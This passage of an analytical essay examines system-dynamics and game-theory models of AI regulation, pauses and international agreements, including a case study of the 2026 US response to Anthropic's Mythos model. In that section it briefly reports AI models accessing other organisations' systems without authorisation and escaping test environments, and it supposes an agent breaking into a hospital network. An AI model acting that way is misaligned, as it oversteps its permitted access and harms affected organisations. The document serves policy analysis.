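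Zhang describes a balancing loop in which using leverage weakens it. Each time one side exploits the other's dependence, the other has more reason to end that dependence. This is the effect b would describe if it acted on effectiveness instead of intensity. So if Washington hopes to exchange chips for Chinese limits on AI, it has more to offer now than it will once Huawei's chips are good enough.

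Zhang nevertheless considers a complete split unlikely. China still needs foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the United States still needs Chinese supply chains, including those for rare earths. In the model's terms, e should shrink as Z rises, because the last connections are the hardest to cut.

### Crises that feed one another

Reddy's diagram joins two familiar structures, an arms race and a falling standard, through one shared variable. *Polycrisis patterns* (Collste, Apetrei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way to study such combinations. A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems, such as climate change, inequality and armed conflict, that make one another worse. The paper extends each of three system archetypes from one problem to several.

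The first pattern, Converging Constraints, describes growth that eventually runs into a limit. For example, profits from combustion engines pay for more engines until the changing climate begins to disrupt production. When several systems approach their limits together, the pressures can strengthen one another. Deepening Divides builds on the "success to the successful" archetype, in which an early winner receives the resources to keep winning. Sytsma's self-reinforcing lead has the same structure. Crisis Deferral covers policies that relieve symptoms while the underlying problem persists or grows. Export controls would be an example if they slowed China for a few years but left it with a chip industry that no controls could restrict, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to conclude that they have this effect.

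Collste and colleagues mention escalation, the archetype closest to an arms race, only as one to add later. They also warn that their diagrams are illustrations that rest on causal assumptions, and that the direction and strength of the links may vary between fields. The same warning applies to Reddy's first arrow, whose sign seems to depend on whether the other parties are allies or rivals.

Their approach is most useful for finding causes outside a model's boundary. On 2 April 2025 the Trump administration announced exceptionally high tariffs, for reasons that had little to do with AI. China responded partly by expanding its own export controls. CSIS places that expansion at the start of the spiral that followed. Neither Reddy's diagram nor the 2025 equations include trade, so a shock like this one can only be exogenous in both.

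## A stock-and-flow model of regulation that limits AI

Reddy's diagram has a balancing loop in which visible harm leads to public demand and then, after a long delay, to regulation. Petillo and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around a similar loop and described it in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a LessWrong post. The four worked in the AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams study AI risk.

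According to the programme's announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, the project team would map the pathways to an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that such a treaty was the best option. The intended users were PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and allied movements. The finished model covers more than a treaty but goes less deeply into diplomacy. It mainly describes how pressure to limit AI arises within a society and what weakens that pressure before it becomes law.

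### Three layers on one scale

The model runs in Insight Maker, an online tool for drawing and simulating stocks and flows. The bottom layer, Reality, holds the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into Perception, which covers the harms AI causes now and those it may cause later. Perception feeds into Response, where industry influence, activism and public concern shape domestic and international regulation. An arrow runs from Response back to Reality because regulation slows the growth of AI.

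Petillo and colleagues put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full AGI, the point at which they expect many of the model's assumptions to break down. A common scale makes it easy to connect quantities as different as lobbying and computing power, but it gives no way to measure them, so a modeller can't tell whether today's AI should count as 0.25 or 0.5. If capability grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year, it will reach 1 in 2.8 years from the lower value and in 1.4 years from the higher one.

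The scale also averages major incidents, which happen at unpredictable times, into a steady "incident rate". One disaster in ten years can have the same average severity as a small mishap every year, yet a parliament might ignore all ten mishaps and pass a law within months of the disaster.

### Growth, safety, grievance and lobbying

The table traces the main chains of cause and effect, with signs that follow from the description in the post.

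| Chain | Minus signs | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → better tools and more investment (+) → capability (+) | 0 | reinforcing |
| Capability → harm (+) → public grievance (+) → regulation (+) → capability (−) | 1 | balancing |
| Capability → economic dependence on AI (+) → lobbying (+) → regulation (−) → capability (−) | 2 | reinforcing |

Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and vested interests lobby to obstruct it. Their relative influence determines how strong the balancing loop is.

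Safety research is harder to classify. Better AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, which increases what they can control in absolute terms, but it also makes the systems they have to control more powerful. If researchers double the strength of their controls while AI becomes three times as capable, their control relative to what they need falls by a third.

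Petillo and colleagues describe safety research as a balancing loop. It does counteract danger, but it also increases capability through a longer loop. More capability improves safety research (plus), which reduces loss of control (minus). Loss of control raises grievance (plus), grievance raises regulation (plus), and regulation lowers capability (minus). The two minus signs cancel, so this loop is reinforcing. Successful safety work removes one of the reasons for regulation, and capability then grows faster. That may be good if the systems really are safe. But if researchers have solved only the problems the public can see, the same loop lets capability grow faster than control.

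The post describes other ways pressure for regulation can weaken. When competition with rivals replaces safety as the dominant story, the goals of regulation change too. Companies can make binding rules seem less necessary by making voluntary commitments with low standards and self-reported results. They can also narrow the meaning of "safety" to minor problems. A visible scandal can disrupt all of this, which is one reason Petillo and colleagues consider the speed and openness of incident response among the most powerful levers in the model.

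### From an incident to a law

Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing breaks into a hospital's network. For the incident to lead to regulation that limits AI, someone first has to disclose it, which is less likely if whistleblowers have weak protection. The public then has to care, politicians have to feel pressure, and a legislature has to pass a rule despite lobbying. Finally, the rule has to slow the technology. Regulators cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and developers may be able to avoid limits on large data centres by spreading training across many small ones.

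Petillo and colleagues emphasise that the effect weakens at each step on such a path, and that each step takes time. This table uses invented numbers to show how the losses combine.

| Step | Share passed on | Strength left | Delay | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident to public awareness | 60% | 60% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Awareness to grievance | 50% | 30% | 2 months | 3 months |
| Grievance to political pressure | 60% | 18% | 6 months | 9 months |
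| Pressure to a rule | 40% | 7% | 12 months | 21 months |
| Rule to slower AI development | 70% | 5% | 6 months | 27 months |

Each step loses at most 60% of the signal it receives, but only 5% of the original signal arrives. By the time it does, capability that grows at 50% a year has tripled.

Petillo and colleagues argue that transparency laws could therefore matter more than their modest demands suggest, because they shorten a government's response to future incidents. A proposed US law of this kind would give developers seven days to report incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Lieu. In the example, raising the first share from 60% to 90% makes the final response 50% stronger. The same proportional increase in any other share would have the same effect, since the shares multiply. Perfect reporting would save at most one month of the 27,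 while halving the legislative step would save six. Transparency is the best place to intervene only if the first step loses the largest share or is the easiest to improve.

The losses further along seem large. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. It contrasts these figures with a stalled AI bill in Britain and American federal policy that has mostly removed barriers for the industry. However, many people who favour regulation when polled may never base a vote on AI or write to a politician about it, in which case their support is lost before lobbyists have to do anything.

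Some losses depend on who suffers the harm. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* discusses an incident involving OpenAI that harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post argues that the political reaction would have been far greater if the victim had been a hospital or an airport and ordinary people had felt the consequences.

Petillo and colleagues look for ways to reduce losses and also for "gain", a step that amplifies the signal. People may react to an incident more strongly than the harm alone would justify, perhaps because of what it implies about the future, and a politician may go further than voters ask. If grievance were 150% of awareness instead of 50%, the final response in the table would triple to 15%. Amplification strengthens a response without ensuring that it is the right one.

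### When a limit catches up with growth

Petillo and colleagues use a small separate model to examine how strong the response has to be. The model has two quantities, a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that restrains it. They report that the outcome depends on the rate at which the gap between capacity and limiter turns into new restraint, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. When this ratio is below 1, capacity grows exponentially. At 1 it grows linearly, and above 1 it levels off.

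The following equations are a reconstruction from that description, not the team's own formulas:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = r(C − L)

C is capacity and L is the limiter. The coefficient a is the rate at which unrestrained capacity produces more capacity, and r is the rate at which the gap produces more restraint. Write G for the gap, C − L. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = (a − r)G,

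so G = G₀e^((a − r)t), where G₀ is the gap at the start. Putting this into the first equation and adding up the growth over time gives

C = C₀ + aG₀(e^((a − r)t) − 1)/(a − r)

when a and r differ, and C = C₀ + aG₀t when they are equal. The table uses a = 0.5 per year, with C = 1 and L = 0 at the start.

| Capacity after | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
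| 5 years | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 23.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 296 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

The reconstruction reproduces all three patterns in the post. As with Richardson's races, an observer can learn almost nothing from the first year about which pattern is under way.

The model also shows why a single strong law is not enough. Suppose a government raises the limiter to 0.9 at once and then adds no more restraint. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.1, but it still grows at 50% a year and is back to 1 after 4.6 years. To stop growth permanently, the government has to keep adding restraint as long as a gap remains.

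Exceeding the critical ratio may not be enough either. When r is greater than a, capacity settles at

C₀ + G₀/(r/a − 1).

Capacity that starts at 1 stops at 2 if the ratio is 2, and at 11 if the ratio is only 1.1. As Petillo and colleagues observe, the initial capacity changes the scale of the graph and not its shape, but the scale matters if there is a level that capacity must not reach. On the larger model's scale, where 1 means full AGI, a government that starts with no restraint keeps capacity below 1 only if the ratio is greater than 1/(1 − C₀). A government that waits until capacity is higher therefore needs a higher ratio. The ratio must be above 1.33 if capacity starts at 0.25, above 2 if it starts at 0.5, and above 5 if it starts at 0.8.

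Two realistic additions change the result further. One is erosion. Rules lapse, regulators lose staff, and developers find ways around old definitions. If the limiter loses 5% of its strength each year, the second equation becomes

dL/dt = r(C − L) − 0.05L.

With r = 1, capacity reaches about 4 after 20 years and then doubles roughly every 16 years, instead of leveling off at 2. Any erosion rate above zero eventually leads to sustained growth. Growth stops only when the limiter equals capacity, but then there is no gap between them to prompt new rules, and the old rules keep decaying.

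The other addition is delay. If restraint responds to the gap as it was a year earlier, capacity with r = 1 peaks at about 2.6, then falls back towards 2. The equations allow that fall, but governments can hardly erase the knowledge of how to build an AI system. With a delay longer than about 1.2 years, capacity and restraint overshoot each other by growing margins. Once the delay reaches 1/a, or two years in this example, no value of r makes the model settle. A stronger response then only produces larger swings, much as in the arms race models with delay of Faria and Martynyuk.

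These properties of the equations are not enough to judge a real law. To subtract L from C, a modeller needs to know how much growth in capability one unit of regulation prevents, which nobody has measured. If a unit of regulation offsets only half a unit of capability, the condition for levelling off becomes r/2 > a. The equations also assume that restraint appears automatically wherever there is a gap, and they leave out elections, courts and lobbyists. They show what kind of response could stop self-reinforcing growth, but not whether any government is capable of it.

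### Washington's response to Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human help, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic shared it with a small group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public, so that defenders could repair their software first, according to AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game*. The American government's response over the next six months gives dates for some of the steps in the stock-and-flow model.

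| Date in 2026 | Step | Legally binding on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic unveils Mythos | – |
| 17 April | The White House meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | no |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | no |
| 2 June | An executive order sets up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework | no |
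| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts exports of Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5 | yes |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restriction | – |
| 3 August | The White House declares the framework complete but keeps it secret | no |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety | no |

The early steps were quick. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that within about two weeks Amodei was at the White House for a meeting that both sides described positively. Claims Journal (2026) reported that by early May the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had become more involved, and the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)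 called the testing agreements a sharp change for an administration that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails.

Officials responded to Anthropic's announcement of a dangerous ability without waiting for public grievance to build up. Petillo and colleagues concluded that anything that skips steps on the path to regulation is critical, and the speed of these first weeks supports that conclusion. However, the shortcut depended on Anthropic's willingness to publicise what its model could do.

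The strength of regulation fell faster than attention did. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. AEI notes that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, retreated from the idea that same evening. The June order produced a voluntary framework. Two months later, the White House would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

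The export restriction was the exception. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including some of its own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). This was the strongest measure of the six months. It came a little over two months after the announcement and lasted 18 days, but its effects outlasted it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart calls the result an ad hoc licensing regime, in which officials set standards in secret and enforce them at their discretion.

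In the pausing model, a limit on capability reduces harm, but the June shutdown shows that it need not. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that no rules described how the government could turn such a model off, and argues that the models may improve security on balance. When a model is shut down, defenders who use it to find vulnerabilities lose access at the same time as attackers. Lawfare warns more generally that future shocks of this kind may provoke counterproductive political reactions. Both points weaken the case for amplifying the public's response, unless someone has planned that response in advance. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that companies and officials need a regulatory system with a more stable equilibrium.

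The September accord is the hardest step to time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it nearly six months after the unveiling. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects its wording to more recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Without these incidents, the accord might have come later or not at all, so the six-month gap does not measure the response to Mythos alone.

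The accord is modest but more specific than many earlier pledges. Under it, companies that train frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the process. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. According to Mascellino, the text leaves open the possibility that turning the measures into law will eventually make sense.

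The pausing model's link from voluntary commitments to regulation concerns whether such an accord prepares the way for binding rules or replaces them. The companies had a reason to prefer replacement. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw cooperation as a way to avoid more draconian steps, and its sources expected an agreement "within weeks at most". If they had something like the accord in mind, it took 21 weeks. The external audit is a stronger commitment than the self-reported standards that Petillo and colleagues worry about, and a later law could adopt it. But the accord is only one signed page of principles, which is not enough to determine whether it will lead to binding rules or replace them.

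An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's head of safety testing, Logan Graham, that other leading companies would match Mythos's abilities within six to 18 months. Counting from April, the early end of that range is October 2026. The accord came just before then, but it does not limit what the companies may build. In terms of the small model, the government noticed the gap early enough but added little lasting restraint.

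The European Union's AI Act was in place before Mythos appeared. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and to reduce systemic risks, as Just Security explains. An existing law avoids the long wait for a legislature to act, but lawmakers can weaken it before it takes full effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that European lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key provisions.

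The dates needed to fit this case to the model are easy to find, but to estimate r, a modeller would also have to rate the accord on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who regards outside audits as the start of real oversight might choose 0.3, while someone who notices that no one can enforce them might choose 0.05, and the simulation would run with either value.

### The dispute over World Dynamics

Critics have raised this objection to system dynamics for more than fifty years. In 1971 Forrester published *World Dynamics*, which modeled the world with five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital devoted to farming, natural resources and pollution. A group led by Donella and Dennis Meadows followed in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, which was based on a larger model called World3 and sold millions of copies. In World3's standard run, population and industry grow until resources run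 short, and then both decline during the twenty-first century.

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's book in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", complaining that none of the model's relationships came from data or empirical studies. As Nordhaus read the equations, population grew faster as people became better off, whereas birth rates in real countries tend to fall as incomes rise. The model also had no technical progress and no way to substitute a plentiful resource for a scarce one. When Nordhaus changed such assumptions, the model could produce continued growth instead of decline.

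In 1974, Forrester and two colleagues, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass, replied that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of a model in which several operate together, and had compared it with data in which all of them vary at once. Food, crowding and pollution also affect population in *World Dynamics*, so a plot of population growth against income does not test the equation for living standards alone. Forrester also argued that people who reject a computer model still act on a mental model, whose assumptions are harder to inspect. The Meadows group described its graphs as indications of how the system tends to behave, not as exact predictions.

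The reply about birth rates was a fair answer to a technical criticism. The reply about tendencies is weaker, because Nordhaus had shown that the tendency could change. A modeller may still learn something from a model that can't tell whether collapse comes in 2030 or 2060, but if a reasonable change to one assumption removes the collapse, the modeller has learned mainly that the assumption needs evidence. The limiter equations have the same weakness, because erosion of five per cent a year turns their plateau into unlimited growth.

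World3 is easier to test than the pausing model because population, food and industrial output have units, so later researchers could compare its runs with what happened. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found that the data came closest to two scenarios with quite different endings, but these had not yet diverged enough for her to choose between them. The result is modest after half a century, but the comparison did test the model. A comparable test of the pausing model would need a measurable definition of public grievance, such as the share of adults who name AI among their country's most important problems.

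### Plausible outcomes as a test

Petillo and colleagues address this objection, which they call the "reification trap", by replying that critics confuse being specific with being confident. Writing an equation requires a modeller to state a belief exactly, and the result is often uncomfortable. As they worked, their list of known unknowns grew. They regard the causal diagram as the main product and use the simulation mostly to check that the diagram is consistent.

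The team's method gives this reply some weight. They first described causes and effects in plain English. Some of them then searched the research literature for evidence for and against these descriptions, while others turned them into diagrams. When a link was hard to write as an equation, or the model produced an unreasonable result, they took this to mean that they needed to do more research. Such exactness can expose mistaken assumptions. For example, specifying the sign of the safety-research loop makes it harder to assume, as one easily can in ordinary prose, that whatever makes AI safer also slows it down.

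Petillo and colleagues judge the model by their own sense of which outcomes are plausible, and reconsider its logic when a result seems implausible. This can catch gross errors, such as a simulation in which AI reached full generality decades ago. But if modellers adjust the equations until the output matches their expectations, the match is no longer evidence that they were right. The team was also writing for a movement that wants a pause, and people outside it might find other outcomes plausible.

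A wrong model can also pass the test. In the limiter equations with a = 0.5 and r = 0.25, capacity grows from 1 to about 4.4 in four years. With no regulation and a = 0.39, it grows to about 4.8, and the two curves are never more than 8% apart during that time. Both would look plausible to someone who remembers those four years, even though regulation is already slowing AI considerably in the first. By the tenth year, the unregulated capacity is about twice as large.

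Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold, would help expose such problems. Petillo and colleagues call it the natural next step but say they lacked the time and tools for it. Wilmes's thousands of runs show that a modeller can learn a lot this way even when most inputs are guesses. Until someone runs a similar analysis on this model, the claim that incident response is one of the strongest levers remains a hypothesis about the diagram.

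They also write that a result which needs precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error, but in at least one case it would not be. Near the critical ratio, raising r from 0.45 to 0.55 makes capacity stop at 11 instead of growing without limit, and there is no error in the equations. If real governments are close to such a threshold, a small change in how they respond could matter a great deal, and a modeller who removed the sensitivity as a mistake would lose the most important finding.

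## Agreements to restrain AI while computing power grows

In the models described so far, the modeller fixes how a government responds to a rival's arms, an accident or public anger. A government negotiating a pause on AI also has to consider whether the other side will cheat, how soon anyone would notice, and what it could still do by then. Several recent models include this reasoning. Gan (2026) built the most detailed of them, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier AI in 2035 and restart in 2040.

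### A frozen lead and a growing stock of chips

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. Each has a stock of AI capability and a stock of safety knowledge, and both stocks grow through research that uses computing power. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a programme with a constant share of the chips doubles its research speed every year.

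The follower's capability, F_B, grows from two sources:

dF_B/dt = a + δ(F − F_B)

The term a is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows. The other term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, whose capability is F. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower begins six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up if the leader stops, because diffusion slows as the gap closes and the follower has to rely more on its own slow research.

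Under an agreement, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly breaks the pause after a year resumes capability research at twice its initial speed and catches up in 8.6 months. If it breaks the pause after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme, so the window shrinks as the pause continues, even though the visible lead stays the same.

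### When keeping the agreement pays

Inspectors in the model discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that they find nothing within a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Each country values the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody answers in time | T = 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
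| Both keep the pause | C = 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | R = 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the value of what the country has if it survives. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, and the countries split control evenly unless one gets ahead. The last number is the cost of developing AI or of pausing.

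Keeping the agreement pays if C is at least as large as the expected value of cheating:

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R) = 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed to deter a breakout.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will sign if this reduction exceeds the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

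| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | no |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, but the window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, though the burden of doing so would make both countries prefer to race.

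### What moves the date

The clock follows from the growth of computing power, but the date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
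| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never starts |

At month 31.8, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed, and the game no longer applies. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky, and therefore more valuable, without speeding up the follower.

Freezing the number of chips would do more than any of these changes. In Gan's equation, the date of a breakout matters only because computing power has grown by then. Without that growth, the window would stay the same throughout the pause. A cap on yearly purchases would help less, because the stock could keep growing, as in the missile example. Either measure would also limit the chips available to customers, a drawback the model leaves out.

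At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs expected values, as the model assumes. A country that fears a reckless rival would want a better chance, but the most that either country will spend raises it to only 49%. A 90% chance would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

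Gan also treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays frozen for all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it militarily.

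The benefit of a pause also depends on the assumption that the first country to reach the top ends the danger from both programmes. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's programme continues with its own risks, the same pause cuts the total risk only from 99% to 79%.

Very high risk can undermine an agreement instead of supporting it. If racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, its expected value falls to 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and a country that discovers cheating would do better to keep waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival from cheating. In Gan's simulation with risks of this size, safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

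### Pacing without inspectors

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without a treaty. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g < 1. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

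Suppose the companies start level at the threshold, and the risk of disaster beyond it is a constant λ per unit of time. With a discount rate of r, each company's future profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety, and

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk that racing adds, and the right side is the extra profit growth when both companies go faster. Fudenberg and Koh show that below this level, companies that start even cannot keep pacing permanently, because either one gains by racing.

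When λ is above the lower limit, pacing is stable, but racing can be stable too. A leader whose rival races regardless gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, which is more than the two give up together. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, only racing is stable when λ is below 0.5, and only pacing is stable above 1. In between, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier by lowering both limits, which fall to 0.2 and 0.4 at g = 0.8.

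Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also study companies that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A company can then race unnoticed and keep the lead after its rival responds. With the same values and r = 3, pacing at λ = 0.9 survives a lag of up to 0.61, where 1 is the time a company needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed. At λ = 0.6, pacing survives a lag of only up to 0.09. Outside evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the lag.

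This agreement does not weaken over time because the companies' top speed never changes. If more chips raised it from 1 to v, the condition for pacing would become λ ≥ (v − g)(α − β). At λ = 0.9, pacing would fail once the top speed had risen by 40%. If research speed doubled every year, as it does in Gan's model, a 40% rise would take about six months.

### The beliefs that make a moratorium rational

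In both of these models, something has to deter cheating. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that fears a loss of control enough will pause even if its rival races, and their appendix gives the thresholds. Let X be the harm from losing control of superintelligence, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a state which races and wins avoids catastrophe. A smaller σ means that a small lead is more likely to decide the race. For two level states, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome when X is below

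W(1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

and pausing the only stable outcome when X is above

sW(e^((1−s)/σ) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

Between the two values, each state pauses if it trusts the other to do so.

| What both states believe | Only racing is stable below | Only pausing is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk from racing (W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the value (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
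| Luck matters more (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries only a 5% risk (s = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

A government that equates losing control with human extinction would probably put X far above 9 and pause, while one that expects an expensive accident might put it near 1 and race. A moratorium therefore requires governments to agree on how bad the worst case is. It becomes easier if they think second place is worth something or doubt that a small lead will decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a larger chance of winning.

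Getting both states to pause is harder when they are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. In the winner-takes-all case, the leader pauses once X exceeds 1.4, even if the laggard races, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until X reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause encourages the laggard to race, much as an empty threat to restart does in Gan's model.

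These results apply to a moratorium that is in effect a slower, safe race for the same prize. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always gets it, even if both pause. If a lasting ban gave neither state anything, a state would benefit from racing while the other kept to the ban as long as X was below s/(1 − s). In the first row, that threshold is 5.7 instead of 1.6.

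### Inspections that reveal too much

How much inspection a treaty needs depends on whether governments want to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that they would not, because a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to reverse the last two numbers, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If p is the chance that the rival complies, restraint is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will comply. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the threshold would be 50%.

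In Gan's model, countries want to cheat because a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and cooperation 2.5. But this depends on the assumed 20% risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If governments believed the risk was above 34%, a breakout would be worth less than cooperation. A country that expected its rival to comply would then gain nothing by cheating, and inspections would mainly serve to reassure each country that the other was complying.

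Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may help an enemy. For example, an inspector who checks that an army is not using one weapon may learn which weapons it does use. The trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy.

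AI development is generally hard to detect and hard to separate from military AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have neither problem, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep apart from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that this could change if training were spread over many sites or methods became much more efficient.

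The argument is stronger for spotting a new project than for checking a pause in existing data centres. In Gan's model, the same chips serve customers, train stronger systems and support safety research. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but inspectors would have to look inside to learn what the chips are being used for. Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources used, not the harm from exposing secrets. If that harm were as large for each country as the cost of inspections, the total would double, and the agreement in the main example could not start.

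### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also pay the laggard not to race, but the laggard has to trust that the payments will continue. Suppose resuming the race is worthwhile for the laggard only while it is less than 18 months behind, and it is now 12 months behind. If it stops work in return for yearly payments while the leader keeps working, it will be 18 months behind after half a year. The leader can then stop paying, because the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to resume the race. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal.

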